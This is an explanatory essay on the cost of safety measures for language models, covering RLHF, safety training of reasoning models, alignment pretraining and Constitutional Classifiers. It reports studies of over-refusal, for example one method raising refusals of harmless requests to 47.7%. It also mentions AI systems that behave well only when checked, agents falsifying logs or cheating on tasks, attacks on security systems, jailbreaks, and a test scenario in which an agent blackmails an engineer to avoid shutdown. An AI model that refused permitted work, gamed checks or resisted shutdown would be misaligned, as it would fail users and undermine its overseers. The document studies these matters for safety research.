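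Developers have several ways to get variety back. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Verbalized Sampling, which prompts a model for several answers and their likelihoods, and DivPO, which favours rare but good answers when selecting training data. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) proposes combining a base model with an aligned one during text generation. This avoids the one-time cost of retraining but adds the recurring cost of running both models.

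The 2022 InstructGPT results therefore still describe accuracy in ordinary chat models fairly well, where losses are small and partly reversible. They understated the losses in calibration and variety, which the main benchmarks hardly tested. They also predate reasoning models, which safety training can weaken in other ways.

### The case for a negative tax

Companies adopted RLHF voluntarily. It made models more truthful and far more useful, so even a developer interested only in sales would have wanted it. Bai and colleagues conclude that there is "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment". People who think the alignment tax can be negative take RLHF as their main example. If researchers could find more techniques like it, competition would encourage developers to align their models instead of discouraging them.

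This argument depends on comparing RLHF with no RLHF. A careless developer would still use RLHF to make its model helpful, but would leave out the training against harm. Bai and colleagues trained models with and without training against harm, and crowdworkers judging only helpfulness preferred the models trained only to be helpful. The tax is therefore positive when measured against a model trained only to be helpful.

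The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may be small. The crowdworkers who supplied the data on harm picked the worse of two responses, so the models learned what to avoid but rarely saw a good way to handle a harmful request. The conflict was also weaker in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training a reward model, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a 13-million-parameter model but by only 1.5% in a 52-billion-parameter one. They nevertheless think that the conflict is real and that caution may reduce performance slightly.

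InstructGPT was close to the careless developer's product, because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training. The model gave shoplifting tips when asked. When told to be as offensive as possible, it scored 0.400 on an automatic measure of toxicity, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. Obeying such requests counts as alignment in Christiano's narrow sense, but it doesn't protect against misuse.

For dangerous systems, the most important objection to RLHF is that it rewards whatever looks good to a rater. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that once a model's errors become subtle enough, training no longer penalises them properly. They worry that their models may be aligned only "on the surface", and they studied average rather than worst-case behaviour. A system that behaved well only when it expected to be checked could earn as much reward as a trustworthy one. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed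 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that reward signals and safety scores can improve while the alignment they are supposed to measure remains uncertain.

Customers notice every day whether a model follows instructions, but most would never encounter a rare catastrophic failure, so they have little reason to pay extra to prevent one. RLHF can therefore have a negative alignment tax in the chatbot market even if a reliably safe version of a very powerful system would take years longer to build than an unsafe one.

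Ouyang and colleagues accept that their work doesn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. They defend RLHF as a building block in several proposals for aligning such systems, including ones in which AI helps people judge work they could not evaluate alone. RLHF's low cost makes those proposals cheaper to try, but each adds further steps whose costs InstructGPT's benchmarks could not measure.

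## Safety training that weakens reasoning models

Unlike InstructGPT, a reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often hundreds of words long, which makes it much better at mathematics and science. OpenAI released the first large one, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 openly four months later. When researchers gave open reasoning models safety training, some of the losses in capability were much larger than those from early RLHF.

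In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a smaller relative of R1 that they call DeepSeek32B. All three started as the same chat model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but had different reasoning training. They trained each model to imitate refusals of 1,000 harmful requests, in five passes through the data.

They compared two kinds of safety data. In DirectRefusal, the reasoning before every refusal is the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and specific to the request. It might cover why someone would ask, the relevant law and who could get hurt. The table shows the results for s1.1-32B. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

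| Version of the model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Reasoning average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% |
| Reasoning model + DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% |
| Reasoning model + SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% |

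DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, to below that of the original chat model. SafeChain lowered the score by 7 points, and the model still gave harmful answers almost twice as often as the chat model. Much of this safety training only repaired damage from reasoning training, which had raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.7% to 60.4%.

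On the other two models, DirectRefusal lowered GPQA scores by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered DeepSeek32B's score by only 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B's score fell 8 points with SafeChain, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

AIME has only 30 problems, so a 10-point fall there means three more wrong answers, but the 43-point fall on MATH-500 is far too large to be chance. The safety stage was crude, though. It contained no mathematics and no harmless requests, and it relied on imitation, while DeepSeek used reinforcement learning for R1's final stage. Huang and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Their figures show how much careless safety training can weaken a model's reasoning, and a competent developer would probably do less damage.

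### Why short refusals cost more

DirectRefusal trains the model 5,000 times to stop thinking after one sentence. If the model also starts to think less about mathematics problems, it loses the intermediate steps that made it good at solving them. This is a natural explanation for weaker reasoning, but Huang and colleagues didn't report how much their models wrote on mathematics problems after safety training.

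They suggested another explanation, that a model loses less reasoning ability when the safety examples resemble its own writing. The SafeChain examples came from a larger model in the same family as DeepSeek32B, which lost only 1 point. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on s1.1-7B, a smaller model, by having it reword the safety examples before training it on them. Its average reasoning score before any safety training was 57.8%.

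| Safety data | Reasoning after training on original examples | Reasoning after training on reworded examples |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% |

The R1-ACT examples contain structured reasoning about whether a request is harmful, yet training on them reduced reasoning ability almost as much as training on DirectRefusal did. Including reasoning in the examples is therefore not enough to prevent the loss. Rewording the DirectRefusal examples recovered most of the lost ability, while the share of safe answers fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%.

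The experiment can't fully separate the effect of style from that of length, because a model that rewords a one-sentence thought may also expand it. The scores also look odd, since s1.1-7B scored only half as well as an ordinary chat model on one of the four tests even before safety training. It may have run out of space, because the models had at most 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering. That limit was the same before and after rewording, so the comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

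Long reasoning does little to improve safety. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that short or template reasoning made models about as safe as long reasoning did, while examples without reasoning either failed to improve safety or harmed reasoning. Deciding whether to refuse usually takes much less thought than solving a mathematics problem.

### Safety updates that overwrite other abilities

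Most researchers in this area, including Sun and colleagues, attribute the loss to interference, meaning that training on refusals also changes parameters the model needs for other tasks, such as algebra.

The best evidence for this comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They kept the DirectRefusal data but restricted how training could change the model. Each layer of a network contains large tables of parameters, or matrices. Ordinary training can change every entry separately. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original matrix $W$ and adds a much simpler one:

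$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and the rank $r$ limits how complicated the change can be. With $r = 1$, $B$ is a single column and $A$ is a single row. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, this leaves 10,000 numbers to adjust instead of 25 million.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this on three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models became about as safe as they did under ordinary training, and their scores in mathematics, science and coding stayed close to the original ones. Training on short refusals therefore doesn't have to weaken reasoning much. In one of the models, ordinary training had changed most layers along roughly 40 to 100 directions. Refusal seems to need only one or a few, so most of that change was probably unnecessary.

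LoRA doesn't work for every model. It failed on a small chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain this with a simplified linear model, in which the damage to an old ability grows with the number of unneeded directions in the update and shrinks with the number of directions the ability occupies. Reasoning plausibly occupies many directions because it is complicated, so it can tolerate some interference. Sun and colleagues also got poor results from LoRA on chat models. After two stages of safety training with LoRA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score for following precise instructions fell from 64.3 to 29.4.

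### Orthogonal gradient projection

Instead of limiting how complicated the update can be, Sun and colleagues choose which directions it must avoid. Their method uses gradients. A gradient has one number for each parameter, which gives how fast the model's error rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the error by moving the parameters a small step against the gradient. The method adds a correction to each step:

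1. Take a small sample of problems for each general ability worth protecting, such as truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the model's error on each sample.
2. Convert these gradients into directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ that have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, dropping near-duplicates.
3. Compute the gradient $g$ of the error on a batch of safety examples.
4. Subtract the part of $g$ that lies along the protected directions:

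$$\tilde{g} = g - \sum_j (g \cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

5. Move the parameters against $\tilde{g}$, and estimate the protected directions again every few steps.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The gradient of its general error is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the protected direction is (0.6, 0.8). The safety gradient is (5, −10). Its dot product with the protected direction is 5 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.8 = −5, so the part to remove is −5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−3, −4). Subtracting this leaves a safety gradient of (8, −6).

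With a step size of 0.01, ordinary training would change the parameters by (−0.05, +0.10). This lowers the safety error by about 1.25 but raises the general error by about 0.25. The corrected step is (−0.08, +0.06), which lowers the safety error by about 1.00 and leaves the general error unchanged. The correction therefore reduces progress on safety by a fifth. These estimates are accurate only for small steps, because the gradients change as the parameters move.

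Sun and colleagues tested the method on chat models. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores after one stage of safety training.

| Test | Before | Ordinary safety training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject: refusing forbidden requests | 44.8 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| WildChat: another safety test | 16.0 | 64.2 | 57.6 |
| IFEval: following precise instructions | 64.3 | 57.3 | 63.0 |
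| MMLU: general knowledge | 73.5 | 72.0 | 73.2 |
| SimpleQA: short factual questions | 3.3 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| AdvGLUE: coping with misleading wording | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.7 |

Projection recovered most of the lost instruction-following ability and slightly reduced safety, but it barely improved AdvGLUE performance. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it recovered only about a third of the lost instruction-following ability.

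The paper's summary figure makes the improvement look more general than it is. It averages the percentage changes on ten tests, and projection raises that average from 33.9% to 39.1%. Without SimpleQA, the average would fall. The SimpleQA score goes from 0.8 to 3.6, which is a very large percentage change even though the model still gets almost every question wrong. The instruction-following result is better evidence of improvement.

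Projection lengthened this training stage from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing in general data, the remedy closest to the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, took just over 4 hours. Projection therefore replaces a lasting performance loss with a modest, one-time increase in training time.

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar method for reinforcement learning. The researchers record the signals $K$ that a layer receives while the model works on general problems, and allow only changes $\Delta$ to the layer's weights $W$ for which $\Delta K = 0$. The layer then responds to those signals exactly as before, since $(W + \Delta)K = WK$. They report almost no loss on seven general tests, again with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

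### SAVeR² and rewards for reasoning about safety

In *SAVeR²*, a separate group (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models with a correction similar to orthogonal gradient projection and also teaches them to reason about safety. They begin with a short warm-up on 100 prompts and then choose training problems of moderate difficulty. To measure a problem's difficulty, they have the model answer it several times and subtract the average reward from 1. If the model nearly always succeeds, its answers all earn about the same reward, so it learns almost nothing from reinforcement learning on that problem. When they chose problems at random instead, training never converged.

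The mathematics reward comes from comparing the answer with a known one, and the coding reward comes from running the program. Four safety rewards favour reasoning that assesses whether a request is harmful, responses without harmful content, answers that agree with the reasoning, and refusals that include useful advice. The researchers call all of these rewards verifiable, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scores the safety ones, using guidelines written for each request. A model could more easily get an undeserved reward from GPT-4o than from a comparison with a known answer.

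Training combines the safety gradient $g_s$ with a reasoning gradient $g_r$, after correcting the safety gradient:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\|g_r\|^2}\, g_r$$

SAVeR² corrects the safety gradient only when it conflicts with the reasoning gradient, meaning that their dot product is negative. In the two-parameter example the dot product is −25, so the result is again (8, −6). If the safety gradient had been (5, 10), the safety step would also have improved reasoning. SAVeR² would have left that gradient unchanged, whereas orthogonal gradient projection would have removed the part that improved reasoning.

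The next table gives average scores on safety tests and on five general tests for two of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. STAR-1 trains models on refusals that include worked reasoning, and TARS is another reinforcement learning method for safety. PPO is the algorithm OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and here it uses a single reward for safe responses.

| Method | Safety, 7B model | General, 7B model | Safety, 14B model | General, 14B model |
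|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 44.0 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 73.4 |
| STAR-1 | 82.8 | 61.5 | 87.2 | 68.7 |
| TARS | 73.0 | 63.5 | 84.4 | 72.6 |
| PPO | 83.5 | 62.1 | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| SAVeR² | 92.8 | 64.8 | 94.3 | 73.8 |

SAVeR² is safer than every baseline in the table and loses less general ability. The measured tax on the 7-billion-parameter model averages 0.7 points, but its score on a coding test fell by 6 points. The larger model's average rose slightly, but the one extra AIME problem it solved accounts for more than the whole gain.

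The choice of baseline also favors SAVeR², which trains on mathematics and coding problems as well as safety, while the untreated models got no such extra training. A developer unconcerned with safety could train a model on the same problems without the safety rewards, and it might score higher than either the SAVeR² models or the untreated ones. The tax measured against that model could be larger.

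Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1. Its score on a test of safety in the reasoning itself rose from 38.0 to 73.0, while its general knowledge score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This is useful evidence that the method works on a large model, although the knowledge test is the only general test in the main comparison.

### What refusal tests leave out

These papers measure safety mostly by whether a model refuses harmful requests, and a model can do well on such tests by refusing too much. Before safety training, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, many of which look dangerous. SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training lowered it to 22.3%, but the average on two safety tests also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1. The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused 47.7%, so the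 92.8 reported there apparently comes from that version. A mathematics benchmark can't detect excessive refusal, because mathematics problems don't look dangerous.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models trained on DirectRefusal or STAR-1 refuse harmless requests much more often than models trained on SafeChain, which tend to attempt any request. Models trained with the paper's own method also refused harmless requests when given 500 training examples, but almost never did when given 3,000, so more data may reduce the problem.

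Apart from the full R1, the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer. A leading developer has far more data and computing power to repair losses, but it also needs its models to do more than refuse requests. None of these experiments tested whether a model working alone on a long task would break rules or hide what it had done. Refusal can be added with little loss of reasoning ability partly because it seems to involve so few directions. A reliable effort to do what the operator wants is probably more complicated, and in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model a low-rank update can't produce a complicated behaviour.

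### When later training wears safety away

Developers often keep training a model after its safety stage, and customers fine-tune open models on their own data. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such training can damage safety even when it is unrelated to safety and its updates start out at right angles to the directions that safety depends on.

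Their argument is that the gradient turns as the parameters move. If $g$ is the gradient of the new task at the start and $H$ describes how that gradient changes from place to place, then after training for a time $t$ the parameters have moved by approximately

$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2} Hg$$

The first term may avoid the safety directions completely, but the second can still point into them. The drift into those directions then grows with the square of training time, $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of the drift, so it grows with $t^4$. Training for twice as long does about 16 times as much damage, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly.

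Springer and colleagues prove that the damage is unavoidable early in training if three conditions hold. Safety must depend strongly on a small number of directions, the new task's gradient must start almost at right angles to them, and the curvature $H$ must bend the path towards them. Their experiments confirm that safety is concentrated in a few directions. They did not measure the bending, because doing so requires too much computation for language models, so the fourth-power law remains untested.

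The damage is real but varies by model and training method. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 school mathematics problems raised the score of one 1.7-billion-parameter model from 1.24 to 3.42. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 1.11 to 1.38, and with LoRA it stayed about the same, at 1.10.

The same geometry is a problem for methods that protect general ability, because the directions they protect also change during training. In one experiment, when Sun and colleagues estimated these directions only once, the model scored 1.5 on SimpleQA, no better than the 1.6 it scored without protection. When they re-estimated the directions every five steps, the score rose to 3.4. Springer and colleagues also say that a projection must track the sensitive directions as they move.

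Some later training may not reduce safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, report that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards improved reasoning while maintaining or improving safety. They also prove that average safety stays constant if safe and unsafe lines of reasoning are equally likely to succeed. For example, if 90% of successful attempts and 90% of failed attempts are safe, then training the model to succeed more often leaves 90% of its attempts safe. This assumption is plausible for school mathematics, but much less so for hacking tasks like those OpenAI gave its Sol model, where attacking the surrounding security systems could be the easiest way to succeed.

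The tax on safety training therefore recurs whenever someone trains the model further. After each later round, a careful developer has to test the model again and may have to repeat the safety training. The safety training takes little computing. Huang and colleagues' safety stage took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, and Xie and colleagues found that as few as 10 examples were enough to make a model refuse. The testing and any loss of ability are more serious because both can recur with every round, though AI agents that search for better training methods might reduce the loss. A developer can also leave safety training until last or mix safety examples into every stage, but it can't do either when customers download an open model and train it themselves.

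## Putting alignment into pretraining

Safety training after pretraining can weaken a model's other abilities, and later training can undo its effects. Some researchers therefore try to shape a model's behaviour during pretraining, which supplies most of the text it is trained on. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the simple approach of adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data.

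A model learns about AI from its pretraining text, which includes science fiction about evil machines and research papers about AI systems that deceive people. When a prompt identifies the model as an AI assistant, it may behave like the AIs described in that text. Tice and colleagues call it self-fulfilling misalignment when this leads the model to behave badly. If they are right, documents about well-behaved AI should have the opposite effect.

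### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining, a final stage of pretraining on better data, added another 50 billion tokens. To measure alignment, they had the model Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values.

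For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and chooses the aligned action. The documents included news stories, research papers and film summaries, and often explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They made up about 1% of the training data. The textbook questions had no such documents, so they test whether the effect spreads.

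They also trained a model on documents about misaligned AI, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. All the models then had the same post-training. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned action. The last column is for models told to be "helpful, honest, and harmless".

| Pretraining data | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Article questions, after post-training |
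|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Without that instruction, the aligned documents lowered the final rate from 35% to 13%, so the benefit survived post-training. Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that is already familiar with it.

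The documents closely resemble the test, which probably explains much of the improvement. Stories about a kind AI in an ordinary plot helped much less. The ordinary model is also a weak baseline. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action only 8% of the time when given the same instruction. A developer with a better training recipe might gain less from adding the documents.

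The researchers also tested whether later training reduces the benefit. They trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python programming and multiple-choice questions, and the misalignment rates stayed about the same. The rates were also stable in models trained without the aligned documents, so the documents may not be the reason for the stability.

### Lost ability and difficulty of implementation

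The aligned documents lowered the average score on seven general benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, depending on when the researchers added them. The table gives that average and the scores on four of the seven benchmarks, all measured after post-training.

| Pretraining data | Average | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC Easy (school science) | PIQA (everyday physics) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
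| Ordinary web text | 49 | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 45 | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 |
| Aligned documents only at the end | 47 | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 |
| Discussion of AI removed, aligned documents throughout | 47 | 53 | 84 | 66 | 24 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 46 | 51 | 80 | 54 | 37 |

Misaligned documents lowered the scores almost as much as aligned ones, so learning to behave well probably didn't cause the drop. The losses also fell on different tests in different versions of the model. The version trained with aligned documents throughout lost 11 points on PIQA, but it lost none when the researchers also removed other discussion of AI. Some of this variation is probably chance, since they could train each version only once. They also note that the web dataset's creators had tuned it for several of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything could lower the scores.

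Tice and colleagues count both lost ability and the complexity of implementing a method as the tax. A complicated method can put off even a well-funded developer, because engineers have to make it work with the rest of the training process and debug it when it fails. This overlaps with Leike's development tax, but the risk of breaking a system that already works doesn't appear in a budget.

By this standard, adding documents takes little extra work, because a developer needs only more files in the training data and no new algorithm or network design. Removing discussion of AI is harder. The researchers' list of forbidden terms caught 9.3% of the pretraining data, some of it presumably useful, and they consider such a crude filter unsuitable for a commercial model. When combined with aligned documents, the filter lowered the final misalignment rate only from 9% to 7%.

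### Modular pretraining

Implementation is a bigger obstacle for a method that AE Studio researchers developed with Anthropic. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which is meant to confine dual-use knowledge, which can help or harm, to parts of a model that the developer can switch off. A vetted laboratory could then use a model with knowledge of advanced virology, while the public used a version without it.

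Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. They sit beside the layer's main block, and the layer adds up the outputs of whichever parts are on:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $h_{\text{in}}$ is the layer's input, $E_1$ is the main block and the other $E_i$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if $E_i$ is on and 0 if it is off, and the main block is always on.

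When the model trains on virology text, the main block and the virology module both contribute to its predictions. The module always learns from the text, but the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time (about half in the main experiment), so specialised knowledge collects in the module. During general training, the method sometimes switches on a random module so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are present. Each of the four modules can be kept or removed, so one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model.

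Roland and colleagues trained a small model with GRAM on children's stories, using four story topics in place of dangerous subjects. Its general score was 0.94, meaning that it predicted text as well as an ordinary model does after 94% of its training. Models trained without those topics scored 0.96, so GRAM itself accounted for little of the loss. With 20 topics, the general score was about 0.88, which would be a substantial loss for a developer that spends most of its computing power on training.

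A larger model, with 800 million parameters, learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in separate modules. Its general performance was close to an ordinary model's. The researchers had shrunk the main block of the story model to make room for the modules, but here they kept it at full size, so each active module added 10% to the parameters in that part of the network. For customers who use a module, the model would need these extra parameters every time it runs. With every module removed, it would be no larger than an ordinary model.

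Training took as much computation as one ordinary run, whereas training five separate models on differently filtered data would have taken five times as much. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, even after about half a million tokens of further training meant to restore the knowledge. The same further training mostly reversed the effects of an "unlearning" method applied to a finished model.

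The researchers also tested a simpler alternative, in which they trained a model without the sensitive subjects and then taught it each one through a separate, removable LoRA adapter. This matched GRAM in the main comparison, but GRAM did better when several subjects were enabled at once and when half the training data had no subject labels. Developers already use LoRA widely, so they may prefer it unless they need GRAM's advantages. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that GRAM would take significant effort to implement and that developers may want to avoid the complexity. In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and is "not sure it ever will".

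GRAM limits misuse but doesn't change the model's aims. A model inclined to deceive its operator would still be inclined to do so without its virology module, although it would be less able to help make a pathogen. The method could reduce the harm from refusing legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, but it doesn't address the tax Christiano described. It may also fail where dangerous knowledge is too closely tied to general knowledge, which may be the case in parts of biology.

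### From questionnaires to agents

Tice and colleagues measured alignment by asking small models to choose between two options. Their results may not carry over to frontier agents, which may work for hours, use tools and encounter chances to misbehave that aren't labelled as tests. These agents also undergo far more reinforcement learning, which could override what they learned from pretraining documents.

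OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. Between pretraining and post-training, one version trained on 230,000 aligned documents, another on 230,000 misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three were then trained to reason through reinforcement learning, without any safety training.

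On the original questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In conversation tests, the aligned and misaligned documents mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. In agentic tests, which included chances to falsify logs and cheat on impossible programming tasks, the three averages did not differ significantly, so OpenAI found no clear benefit for agents. It also found no significant difference in general capabilities.

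Other documents may work better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on documents about the company's constitution (its written account of how its Claude models should behave) and on stories about admirable AI. In a fictional scenario where an agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has applied the study's techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that it found any loss of ability acceptable.

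This is good evidence that documents can affect how agents behave, but weaker evidence for adding them during pretraining, because Anthropic added them afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues also lowered misaligned behaviour across three agentic tests from 22% to about 1% with ordinary chat data, using three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user about an ethical dilemma.

Later training can also override the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI systems that follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted,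 the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the figure fell to 13%.

In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the 77-point difference in their behaviour. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, but real training data could easily contain a few examples that reward the wrong behaviour. For now, the low cost of adding documents is better established than the benefit, and a developer that relies on agents would still have to pay for other safety measures.

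### Mistakes found after pretraining

Pretraining is usually the most expensive stage of training, so mistakes in it can be very expensive to fix. Suppose a developer discovers after post-training that its pretraining documents have taught the model to obey anyone who claims to be its maker. If further training doesn't fix this, the developer has to correct the documents and repeat pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' runs cost about $35,000, but training a frontier model costs far more. OpenAI chose to intervene in midtraining because this is "easier to derisk" than intervening in pretraining and so more likely to be adopted.

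Mistakes take much less retraining to correct if the documents are added late. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining. When the model was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, its final misalignment rate was 9%, the same as when the documents were included throughout training. To correct a mistake, a developer would have to repeat only those billion tokens and the post-training, which together use about 1% of all the training tokens.

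But late documents may not change a model's values as deeply as early ones. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues inserted short comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, in which an imagined assistant judges the text by a written set of values. Adding the comments only at the end made models resist attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but it did not reduce risky choices in moral dilemmas, as adding them from the start did. On those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points in one with 3 billion, which also trained on five times as much text. Two small models are too few to establish a trend, but if the advantage keeps growing with scale, developers will have to choose between adding documents early for a deeper effect and adding them late so that mistakes are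 cheaper to correct.

Some mistakes may disappear without a new pretraining run. When Tice and colleagues added misaligned documents throughout pretraining, the documents did no lasting harm on their test. But when they added them only at the end, the model still chose the misaligned action about 46% of the time after post-training, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. A late mistake costs little to correct if the developer notices it.

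GRAM has a similar weakness, because the developer must choose the sensitive subjects before training starts. If a new kind of misuse appears after release, the developer has no module to remove and would have to retrain the model or rely on refusals and filters.

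## Safeguards that run alongside a deployed model

A developer that discovers a new kind of misuse after releasing a model can use a second model to screen requests and answers, without retraining the first. The screening uses extra computing power on every request and blocks some harmless requests by mistake.

The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it protects against misuse rather than misalignment. Anthropic has published the costs of two generations, about a year apart.

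### How the classifiers work

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but some users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) adds two classifiers as further barriers. Each is a language model that estimates whether a text is harmful.

The input classifier reads the request. The output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and, after every token, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Because the check runs continuously, users can read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for the full answer to be checked.

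The classifiers learn from a "constitution", which here means a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, not the document that describes how Claude should behave. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. Language models write example requests and answers for both kinds of subject, and the classifiers train on these. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples without changing the main model.

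Sharma and colleagues prioritized protection in their first prototype, which refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and was far too cautious to sell. They then expanded the permitted list, adjusted the thresholds, varied the training examples more, and built the new classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improved version refused an additional 0.38% of conversations and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. In automated tests, the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to less than 5%.

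The 0.38% is a rough figure because it represents only about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, and the true rate could easily be 0.2% or 0.5%. It also comes from a version that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules for all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. How much traffic a filter wrongly refuses therefore depends on how many subjects the developer wants to block.

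### A cheap check before an expensive one

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) began by replacing the two classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless out of context. This improved protection but took 50% more computing power than the first generation.

To bring the cost down, they arranged the classifiers in a cascade. A cheap classifier checks everything, and only the cases it finds suspicious go to an expensive one. The idea is older than language models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits Viola and Jones, whose 2001 system for detecting objects in images used a cheap first layer to dismiss most candidates. If the first check costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and a share $e$ of requests goes on to the second, the average cost per request is

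$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

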